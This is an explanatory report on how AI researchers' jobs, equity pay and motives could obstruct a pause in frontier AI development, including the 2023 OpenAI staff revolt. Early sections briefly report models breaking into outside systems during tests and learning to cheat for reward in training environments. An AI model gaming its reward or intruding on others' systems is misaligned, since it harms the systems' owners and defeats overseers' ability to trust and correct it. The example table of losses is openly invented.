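# Jobs and careers as an obstacle to pausing AI development, and programmes for the developers a pause would displace

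## What a pause would ask of the people who build AI

A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt to making AI systems more capable than those that exist. A company or a state could pause alone, or several states could agree to pause together. People who call for a pause mostly fear that companies will build systems they cannot control before anyone knows how to make them safe. A pause would temporarily or permanently take away the work of several thousand researchers and engineers, most of them young and very well paid. Their interest in keeping that work may make a pause harder to start or to maintain.

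### What the staff do

A frontier AI company trains AI systems that are among the most capable yet built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Their main product is the large language model, a program that learns its abilities from data instead of following rules written by programmers. In the first stage of training, thousands of specialised chips adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. In the second, the company makes the model more useful, largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scorer rewards success, and training strengthens whatever led to the reward.

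Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more able. The people who do it devise training methods, test them on small models, write the software that spreads a training run over a vast number of chips, and build the practice tasks, known as environments. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) gives examples from early March 2026. Anthropic was hiring for a team that builds highly realistic environments where models practise long tasks, and OpenAI was hiring researchers to develop training through self-play and simulators. Safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, understood and under human control, for instance by testing them for dangerous skills or building monitors that catch misbehaviour. Product work turns a finished model into something people can use, such as a coding assistant.

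Capabilities research is hard to separate from safety research. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that both companies traced part of the problem to their reinforcement learning environments, where a model can learn to cheat for its reward. An engineer who fixes such an environment makes the model safer and probably more useful. Whoever writes the rules for a pause has to decide whether that job counts as capabilities or safety work.

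Researchers are also a minority of the people these companies want to hire. In Denain and Hutcheson's count, research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, compared with 31% and 28% for sales and related work. The mix of vacancies may differ a good deal from the mix of current staff. Safety staff are scarcer still. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, reckons that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

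### Kinds of pause

The smallest kind of pause is a halt by one company. In August 2026 OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then revealed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. According to Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, the main thing OpenAI held back was its largest reinforcement-learning run. Other work continued at both companies. Nolan reports that Anthropic had by then moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. Developers would need some patience during a halt of this length and might have to change teams.

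A conditional pause is a halt that a company has said in advance it will make if a stated danger sign appears. Anthropic published the first well-known promise of this sort in September 2023, in a policy that, in the words *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* quotes, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outran its safeguards. The promise is now narrower. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company commits itself to delay in two situations:

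- It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, with clear evidence that no competitor is close, and it cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- All competitors at that level can make such an argument, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs.

Outside these cases it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. The policy ties "highly capable" to the automation of AI research, and one of its two tests is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The firmest commitment to pause therefore starts to apply at about the point where the researchers' jobs would be in doubt anyway.

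A national law could bind every company in a country. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants individual countries to act immediately, above all the United States, or even California alone. Its proposed law would ban the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, until developers can guarantee their safety. A system counts as more powerful if it has more than 10^12 parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train, or is expected by its developers to outperform GPT-4. Frontier companies passed that threshold long ago, so the law would stop all of them from training their next model. It would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. PauseAI concedes that no country will hold back for long while others go ahead, so it also wants a treaty.

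In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, published a draft of such a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those above 10^22. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about thirty models had already used more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, ten times the limit. The draft also restricts research, because better methods would let developers reach the same ability with fewer chips. The restrictions cover improved training methods for general-purpose systems, training spread over many small sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. If the treaty's technical body bans a line of research outright, states may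 not fund, teach or publish it.

This proposal would burden capabilities researchers far more than the others. Its restrictions could last for decades, and moving to a university would not avoid them. Much product work could continue, because companies could keep selling their existing models and research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or robots for specific tasks, would stay legal. The draft also lets inspectors interview former researchers and track where they work.

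### How many people

Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They started by counting the contributors named in six publications. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470, Google's report on Gemini 1.5 lists 1,135 and Meta's Llama 3 paper lists 559. The papers on three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, list 199, 177 and 168, which brings the total to 2,708. Scher and colleagues rounded this up to 5,000 because Anthropic and xAI publish no comparable lists and other companies may also have the talent.

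Nearly half of the estimate of 5,000 therefore allows for people nobody counted. Contributor lists are also an imprecise measure, since they can include someone who helped for a week and omit a colleague who spent the year on a different model. The estimate is also becoming outdated. Anthropic's total workforce grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). OpenAI planned to grow from roughly 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*. Many of these new employees sell or support products, but 5,000 is now more likely to be too low than too high.

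Many in the field believe that a few hundred people within this group are critical. As evidence, Scher and colleagues cite an interview with David Luan, the head of Amazon's laboratory for advanced AI, who put the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model at "sub-150". That is one executive's opinion about whom he would trust, which is a narrower question than whom the work needs. Beyond the 5,000, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions, perhaps tens of millions, have basic technical knowledge of AI. A company that fears losing its best people is thinking of the few hundred, but any estimate of how fast others could replace them has to consider the 70,000.

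### The argument

The argument that jobs are an obstacle to a pause gets much of its force from events at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff threatened to quit en masse and got their dismissed chief executive back.

1. Several thousand people want to do capabilities research, for the pay, the interest of the problems and the standing it gives them, and often because they believe in it.
2. A pause takes that work away and lowers the value of their shares.
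3. They can respond by leaving for a developer that has not paused, by resisting together inside the company, or by lobbying lawmakers.
4. Executives and governments see this coming.
5. So they do not pause, or they attach conditions that will rarely apply, or they give up early.

The second step has much to do with how these companies pay. According to EconoTimes, stock accounted for $1.9 billion of the rise in Anthropic's personnel costs between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and cash for $510 million. Part of such pay is unvested equity, shares that a company has promised but that the employee does not yet own and usually loses on leaving. Even shares that staff do own are hard to sell while a company is private, except in a company-arranged sale called a tender offer. Equity therefore discourages people from leaving and also gives them a reason to fight a pause. *Some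 thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests telling every recruit on arrival that the company plans to pause one day and that their equity might then collapse in value.

Steps four and five require only that the people in charge expect a revolt, even if none occurs. This makes the argument hard to test, because an executive who quietly decides against a pause leaves little trace of the decision. The evidence has to come from cases in which staff did act, or in which somebody stopped a line of work and had to deal with the people who had been doing it.

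Three channels lead from the staff's interests to a failed pause, and they respond to different remedies.

**Staff leave for rivals that have not paused.** The paused company loses people it will need when work resumes, and a competitor gains them and their knowledge. If only one company pauses, a researcher may only have to cross San Francisco to join a rival. Under an American law they would have to move to another country, and under a worldwide agreement no lawful employer would be left. Garden leave, in which a company pays departing employees who may not yet work for a rival, can reduce these moves for a while. The risk of losing staff can also be a reason to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that without its August pause OpenAI would have lost even more researchers than it already had.

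**Staff can press their own employer** even if they have no other job to go to, through open letters, refusals to work or appeals to politicians. Some also have a vote. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its sale of shares to the public, sets out a class of employee stock that carries votes on certain limited matters. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the board. Staff pressure can favour slower development. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 for an international means of slowing it, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Staff who would act only alongside others can make a conditional pledge, which binds them only once a set number of others have made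 it too.

**Newcomers keep entering.** They take over the work that departing researchers leave, which limits what anyone can achieve by quitting in protest. It also limits programmes that offer pay and projects to move people with dangerous expertise into other work, or that offer pay, work or training to people whose work a decision has stopped. These programmes won't empty a field if employers keep filling the vacancies. Anthropic alone added about 200 people a month, net, between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Employers can probably replace an ordinary engineer quickly, but would be slow to replace one of the few hundred at the top, if that group is as small as Luan thinks. AI may also replace the people who leave. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as having AI systems improve their successors. If that succeeds, many of these jobs will disappear with or without a pause,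 so the people who hold them have less to gain by opposing one.

### Other obstacles

Labour is one of several obstacles to a pause, and AI companies talk more about competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a passage that Lawfare quotes, it wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" and little else. The same reasoning applies to states. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries agreed to pause but there was no enforcement elsewhere, they estimate that the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

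Invested capital is the other large obstacle to a pause. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and those commitments depend on continued growth. Heath finds it hard to imagine a listed company doing what OpenAI did in August without a strong market reaction. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on personnel and $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes, so keeping every employee on full pay through a pause would cost about a third as much as keeping the computers. This comparison somewhat understates pay as an obstacle, because much of that pay is stock, which gives employees the same financial interests as other shareholders.

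These obstacles are linked. A researcher's threat to leave is credible because a rival that has not paused is still hiring. An agreement that bound every developer would greatly weaken that threat, but staff could still lobby against the agreement before anyone signed it.

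## Why ambitious young engineers choose AI companies

The strength of a threat to leave a paused company depends on the offers from its rivals, and in 2025 and 2026 those offers were enormous. Bidding increased sharply in mid-2025, when Meta set up a new AI laboratory and recruited from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta and others offered packages worth more than $100 million, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 36氪. *A.I. Researchers Are Negotiating $250 Million Pay Packages* (2025), by Mike Isaac and Cade Metz of the New York Times, describes the case of Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme. Deitke turned down about $125 million in cash and stock over four years. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, then met him and roughly doubled the offer, which Deitke accepted.

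Hardly anyone gets an offer like that, but ordinary staff at these companies also receive most of their pay as shares. A pause could make those shares worth much less, even if salaries continued.

### Salaries and shares

In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about four times as much in 2025, at $1.5 million per employee across a workforce of about 4,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). A few very large grants probably raise that average, so a typical recent recruit would have received less.

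OpenAI has paid more in stock per employee than any earlier technology start-up. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the average at about 34 times what large technology companies typically paid before going public, and more than seven times what Google paid in 2003. OpenAI's stock pay came to 46% of its revenue, compared with 15% for Google and 6% for Facebook.

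In August 2025, OpenAI gave members of its research and engineering teams one-time bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to Calcalist. Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee* reports that the company also scrapped a rule that new employees had to wait six months before any equity vested. The change made joining OpenAI less risky, but it also made leaving early cheaper, since someone who quits after five months now keeps a few shares.

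Fewer figures are public for Google DeepMind. Its staff receive shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta's staff receive shares in Meta. Both companies are publicly traded, so employees can sell their shares once they vest. Both also earn most of their money from advertising, so a pause would probably hurt their share prices less than it would hurt a company that sells little except AI. The researchers with the most to lose financially are therefore at OpenAI and Anthropic.

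### Turning shares into money

OpenAI reportedly raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). It is still private, so its staff have mostly had to wait for tender offers to sell their shares. The largest tender offer before 2026 was in October 2025, when more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each. The others sold an average of roughly $8 million each. Only people who had held their shares for at least two years could sell, which excluded recent recruits.

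OpenAI's staff sold only about two-thirds of the $10.3 billion in shares that the company had authorised for sale, according to Newsio (2025). Some may have reached the $30 million cap, and others presumably expected the price to keep rising. Anthropic's staff also sold less in early 2026 than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors wanted to buy, possibly because they preferred to wait for the stock-market listing, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). Staff of the two companies had still cashed out $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026), and OpenAI bought back about $7 billion more in August.

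Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Its prospectus showed about 1.77 billion shares underlying employee options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and 1.03 billion tied to restricted stock units (promises of shares that vest over time). At the listing price these were worth $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Employees must pay to exercise their options, which reduces the total by about $5 billion at the average exercise price of $2.91 reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026).

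The average is a poor measure of what a typical engineer held. Cameron cites model-based estimates that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and 600 early employees held more than $100 million. If these estimates are right, the median employee held something like $10 million, less than a quarter of the average.

Most of this wealth is still tied to the share price. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results. If Anthropic paused before reporting those results, these employees would still own at least 90% of their stock.

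Selling shares gives staff less financial reason to oppose a pause, but this applies mainly to people who have been at the company for some time. Someone with $8 million in the bank can live comfortably through a two-year pause. A 25-year-old who joined last spring has sold no shares and may have rent to pay in San Francisco.

### Motives other than money

Pay cannot be the only attraction, since some people turn down larger offers. The other motives matter because a pause would remove some of them but not others.

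Status among peers is one reason ambitious young engineers choose AI companies. Isaac and Metz compare the market for AI researchers to that for professional basketball players, with unofficial agents and entourages. Agarwalla (2023), in *Monetary and social incentives in longtermist careers*, describes how prestige also steers members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, towards AI safety. Influential funders and career advisers treated these jobs as the most important, and paid for fellowships and travel. Local organisers who had chosen such careers became models for newcomers. Agarwalla was reporting personal observations, not survey results, and many of the jobs were at non-profits. Still, the post shows that people can feel social pressure towards AI work even in a community that fears the technology.

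The evidence is better for a second motive, access to computing power. Zuckerberg told the news site The Information in July 2025 that recruits used to ask how large a team they would run, but that AI researchers wanted as few people as possible reporting to them and as many chips as possible. Universities cannot compete on this. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. About 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Pay rose over the same years, so the figures cannot separate the effect of computing access from the effect of pay. But someone who wants to study how the largest models behave during training has very few places to do it.

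Young people can also get responsibility early, partly because the companies grow so fast. Anthropic's workforce grew more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so anyone who stayed throughout that period had been there longer than four-fifths of their colleagues. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) that the company tripled to about 3,000 people in that time, and that a team of fewer than twenty built its coding agent, Codex, in seven weeks. French-Owen had already co-founded a successful company, so his account is better evidence of how quickly the work moves than of how much responsibility new graduates get.

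Belief in the mission is harder to measure. Anthropic has a legal duty to weigh its shareholders' interests against its stated public purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's lasting good. According to the August article by Fore, its recruiters reportedly test whether candidates believe in that purpose by asking how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had answered honestly: "no, I would not be happy if the stock went to 0".

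Interview answers are weak evidence of why engineers join AI companies, especially when some applicants reportedly spend more than $4,000 on private coaching. Engineers' career moves are better evidence. The venture capital firm SignalFire found in its *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025) that 80% of the people Anthropic had hired at least two years earlier were still there, compared with 78% for Google DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the *Big Technology* podcast in July 2025 that many employees had turned down Meta's offers.

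Some of this is surely loyalty to a mission, but anyone who stayed at Anthropic for the mission in 2025 also made a lot of money from its shares. Amodei has reportedly worried that such sums could make it harder to retain employees who are committed to the company's purpose. People who believe in the mission may also disagree about a pause. An engineer who joined because AI might cure diseases may think a pause would lead to deaths, while one who joined because AI might go badly wrong may welcome it.

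Many people in the field also believe that others will build advanced AI even if they don't. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 and told Metz in *'The Godfather of A.I.' Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", which he called the normal excuse. There is some truth in this for an individual engineer, because an employer can usually hire someone else. The belief is also convenient for people in such well-paid jobs, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether they held it before they took the job. The excuse is stronger when only one company pauses, since its rivals carry on, but an enforced pause by every company would remove most of its force.

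The last motive is to make AI safer from inside. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024 and explained why in posts on X. Leike had joined because OpenAI seemed the best place in the world for this research, but had come to disagree with its leaders about priorities and said the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Leike then went to Anthropic, another frontier company. People disagree about whether worried researchers should leave such companies altogether, but safety researchers who stay have access to the newest models and can get their methods into products.

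Engineers at AI companies also earn more. In a comment on Agarwalla's post, Ryan Carey listed higher salaries among the incentives for people who care about AI risk to work at a company that advances capabilities. Another commenter, Nick Laing, asked how many people join such companies to do safety research and later move to capabilities research, but nobody in the discussion had a figure. Most proposals for a pause would let safety research continue, so people who join to do that research would keep their work and might have more chips available for it.

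### How much pay researchers give up for interesting work

If researchers accept lower pay for work they like, a programme for displaced developers would not have to match their old income. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern tested whether biologists make this trade. Some employers let biologists publish and pursue their own questions, and others don't. Comparing the salaries of different people is misleading, because the most able scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom.

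Stern therefore surveyed postdoctoral biologists who had received several job offers and compared the offers made to the same person. In simplified form, the model is:

log(salary of offer *j* to scientist *i*) = *a*ᵢ + *b* × (freedom in offer *j*) + other features of the job

The term *a*ᵢ is a separate constant for each scientist, which captures ability and anything else that raises all of that person's offers alike. The number *b* measures how salary changes with scientific freedom for the same person. Stern found that *b* was negative, with jobs that allowed publication paying roughly a quarter less. Without the separate constants, the ablest scientists' better offers hide this discount.

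This would offset only part of an AI engineer's pay. If an engineer earns a salary of $350,000 and OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock, a quarter of the total is about $460,000, which leaves nearly $1.4 million a year for a public programme to pay. The proportion also comes from biologists' salaries in the 1990s, and there is no good reason to expect it to hold at this level of pay. It could well be higher, since the last few hundred thousand dollars probably matter less to someone who already has millions.

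AI researchers mostly don't have to choose between pay and the research they want to do, as Stern's biologists did. The companies that pay them the most also have the most chips and, in many researchers' view, the most interesting problems. What they mainly give up is the freedom to publish, because the companies keep much of their work secret. A programme could restore that freedom at little cost, and Stern's results suggest that at least some scientists would value it.

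### What else young technical workers can do

Most young people with technical training never get an offer from a frontier AI company, and their other prospects have worsened. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers (*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*). Exposed jobs, such as programming, have many tasks that AI can do. AI may not be the only cause, since Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, 2026).

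Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science in the United States fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose slightly, according to Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%.

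These figures don't show where the missing students went, but on balance they suggest a move away from computing. Frontier AI companies are too small to take in everyone who would once have found an ordinary programming job. In August 2026 Anthropic had more than 500 vacancies, of which just over 60 were in AI research and engineering, and many of those will have gone to experienced people. But the few strong graduates who can get in now have more reason to accept an AI company's offer and stay, because the weak job market may leave them fewer good employers to choose from.

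Senior researchers have more stock to lose in a pause, but junior staff would find it harder to get other work, because the job market has weakened most at their level. In the longer run, smaller computing classes would make departing staff somewhat harder to replace, although the effect may be slight if AI does more of the work.

### One engineer's losses under three kinds of pause

How much an engineer loses depends heavily on how the pause works. In the following example **all the figures are invented**.

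An engineer aged 27 earns $350,000 a year and has just received shares worth $4 million, a quarter of which vest each year. If there were no pause and the share price stayed the same, the engineer would receive $1.4 million in salary and $4 million in shares over four years, or $5.4 million before tax. Suppose instead that a pause lasts for the first two years, and that the shares of any company that pauses lose half their value and do not recover within the four years.

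**(a) Only the employer pauses.** The engineer leaves and, after three months, finds a job at a rival with the same salary and new shares vesting at $1 million a year. The engineer loses three months of salary and vesting.

**(b) All companies pause.** The engineer loses the job and the whole grant, then works for two years at an ordinary software company for $200,000 a year, without shares. When the pause ends, the old employer offers the old salary plus new shares worth $500,000 a year.

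**(c) All companies pause, but salaries continue.** The engineer remains an employee, and the result depends on whether their shares keep vesting during the pause.

| Design | Salary lost | Shares lost | Total lost | Share of $5.4 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| (a) Employer alone | $87,500 | $250,000 | $337,500 | 6% |
| (b) All companies | $300,000 | $3,000,000 | $3,300,000 | 61% |
| (c) Salary kept, vesting continues | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | 37% |
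| (c) Salary kept, vesting stops for two years | $0 | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | 56% |

The engineer loses least under (a), but only if they leave the paused company. Staying on full pay would cost them $2 million, because their shares would be worth half as much.

Under (b), the engineer has no rival to join, and nearly all the loss is in shares. Paying salaries while vesting stops would prevent only $300,000 of the $3.3 million loss. Letting the shares vest as well would prevent another $1 million. (If vesting resumes after the pause, the engineer would get some of that money after the four years end.) The remaining $2 million comes from the fall in the share price, and someone would have to replace it with cash or new shares for the engineer to lose nothing.

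The result depends heavily on how far the shares fall, which nobody can predict. If they lost only a fifth of their value, the loss under (c) with vesting would be $800,000. A colleague who already holds $10 million in vested but unsold stock would lose $5 million if the price halved, and no promise about salaries or vesting would reduce that loss.

The table covers only money. Under (a), the rival can also offer chips, responsibility and status. Under (b) and (c), the engineer spends two years away from frontier work at an age when many people build their reputations. But every competitor does too, so a researcher who cares mostly about keeping up with other researchers would fall behind much less than in a pause by one company.

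## The OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

The hypothetical engineer's biggest loss in a pause came from the fall in the share price. OpenAI's staff faced a similar potential loss in November 2023, when the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within three days nearly all of them had threatened to resign, and within five days Altman had returned. The board had not proposed a pause, so the episode is only indirect evidence of how staff would respond to one. But it shows that AI researchers can overturn a decision by the people who formally control their company.

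### From the dismissal to Altman's return

OpenAI began as a non-profit, and in 2023 a non-profit board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The board's duty was to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI that benefits humanity, not to investors. The six members were Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

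On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them, but gave no details. They also removed Brockman from the board. Brockman and three researchers, Jakub Pachocki, Szymon Sidor and Aleksander Mądry, resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

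By Saturday, lawyers for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, were drawing up papers for a new company that could employ anyone who left OpenAI, according to *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). That night most of OpenAI's staff, including Murati, publicly backed Altman and Brockman, SemiAnalysis reported.

Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's offices on Sunday to negotiate, but the talks failed. The directors also approached Dario Amodei about a deal that might have merged OpenAI with Anthropic, but he refused. The directors then replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, and dozens of employees announced they were resigning. Around midnight in San Francisco, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research group at Microsoft.

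On Monday 20 November, staff sent the board a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless all the directors resigned and Altman returned. "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", they wrote (quoted by Data Center Dynamics). *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported that more than 500 people had signed by that morning. *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (The Irish Times, 2023) put the total at 747 of the 770 employees (97%) by the end of the day, though some reports counted 745 signatures. Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman, was among those who signed.

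Microsoft and the software company Salesforce led the efforts to recruit OpenAI's staff, according to *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023). Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match their pay.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed with two new directors, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman accepted an investigation by outside lawyers. In March 2024 the lawyers concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board.

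When Altman was dismissed, OpenAI's staff were waiting to sell shares to the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, in a tender offer that valued the company at $86 billion. The deal was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet sent any money. Shontell judged it "as good as dead" without Altman, but it went ahead after he came back.

### Why the staff signed

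Nobody surveyed the signatories, so the evidence about their motives is a few anonymous remarks to reporters and some later testimony. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but "millions and millions of dollars and equity are at stake" (Business Insider, cited in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*). A former employee still in touch with the staff called the threat "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". According to Wccftech, which drew on the same reporting, most employees did not want to work for Microsoft, and moving there would have meant losing their OpenAI equity and the tender offer.

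These remarks show that money mattered to some of the staff, but not how many. Money also explains the letter's popularity better than it explains why any one employee signed. Once several hundred people had signed, one more signature hardly changed the chance that the tender offer would go ahead, so an employee who cared only about the money could have left the signing to colleagues.

But signing carried little risk, because the letter did not commit anyone to resigning and Microsoft had promised jobs to those who did. Refusing to sign became riskier as the list grew, because the 23 people who had not signed would be easy to identify if Altman returned. Wccftech reports that some employees felt pressure to sign, and Toner said in May 2024 that many had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. The last few hundred signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what the signatories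 wanted than the first few hundred.

The best evidence of loyalty is what people did before the letter. Brockman and the three researchers resigned on the first day, when they could not know that Microsoft would offer them jobs. Most of the staff publicly backed Altman on Saturday night, before Nadella had announced anything. Some of this support may have resulted from lobbying. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup". Investors were active too, and Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft the letter.

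McCauley was giving evidence in a 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused the company of betraying its founding mission. Two signatories also testified, and both gave reasons for signing that had little to do with money or affection for Altman. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever, who had written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", signed to try to save the company from destruction. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, feared that the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to be devoted to safety, according to a Business Insider report carried by SarkariForms. Both explained their decisions more than two years later, when having signed had become awkward for a critic of Altman. Still, their accounts are plausible, and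 suggest that even people who distrusted Altman could see the letter as the least bad choice.

Employees' equity probably explains much of the urgency, and peer pressure and the low risk of signing explain why the letter was almost unanimous. It is unclear how many would actually have gone to Microsoft.

The directors could not safely treat the threat as a bluff. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats", according to Luciano-Adams. Nadella testified that hiring Altman, the other leaders and potentially much of the staff could have cost Microsoft nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That averages about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees, although the leaders would presumably have received far more.

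### From the revolt to a pause

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a LessWrong post written after the revolt, applies the revolt's lesson to a conditional pause. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. An AGI lab is roughly a frontier AI company.) Its author admits knowing "approximately nothing" about how these companies govern themselves, and assumes they have basically no plans for a pause.

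The post argues that if a company stopped training its most capable models tomorrow, the people who train them would suffer most. Many senior staff would have to change roles, and some people would have little to do. Capabilities researchers are also unusually well placed to resist. They can rally their colleagues because they often have the highest status in the company and have been there for a long time, while most product staff arrived recently. Their skills and inside knowledge would help any rival that hired them, so a company that expects them to leave has a strong incentive not to pause. The author would not be surprised by a backlash as large as the one over Altman's firing.

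Departures would also make other companies more dangerous. If researchers leave a company that paused because its models were becoming dangerous and join one that is further behind, they help it build equally capable models sooner. Each company that builds such models might miss its own warning signs. A badly prepared pause could therefore speed up the development that worries its supporters.

The resignations on the first day fit this account. According to SemiAnalysis, Pachocki and Sidor were key leaders of the work on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

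The revolt is weaker evidence about how staff would react to a pause, because they were not objecting to one. Toner testified that the directors had acted on a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. Safety was part of the dispute. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an account by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, and Toner later found that it had approved only one. But the directors' complaint was that they could not trust Altman, and they did not ask anyone to stop training models. Shear wanted to keep selling OpenAI's products, and the board supported him.

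The signatories complained that the directors had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This was the closest the dispute came to addressing whether OpenAI should continue its work. But an employee could object to letting the company be destroyed and still accept a halt to some of its training runs.

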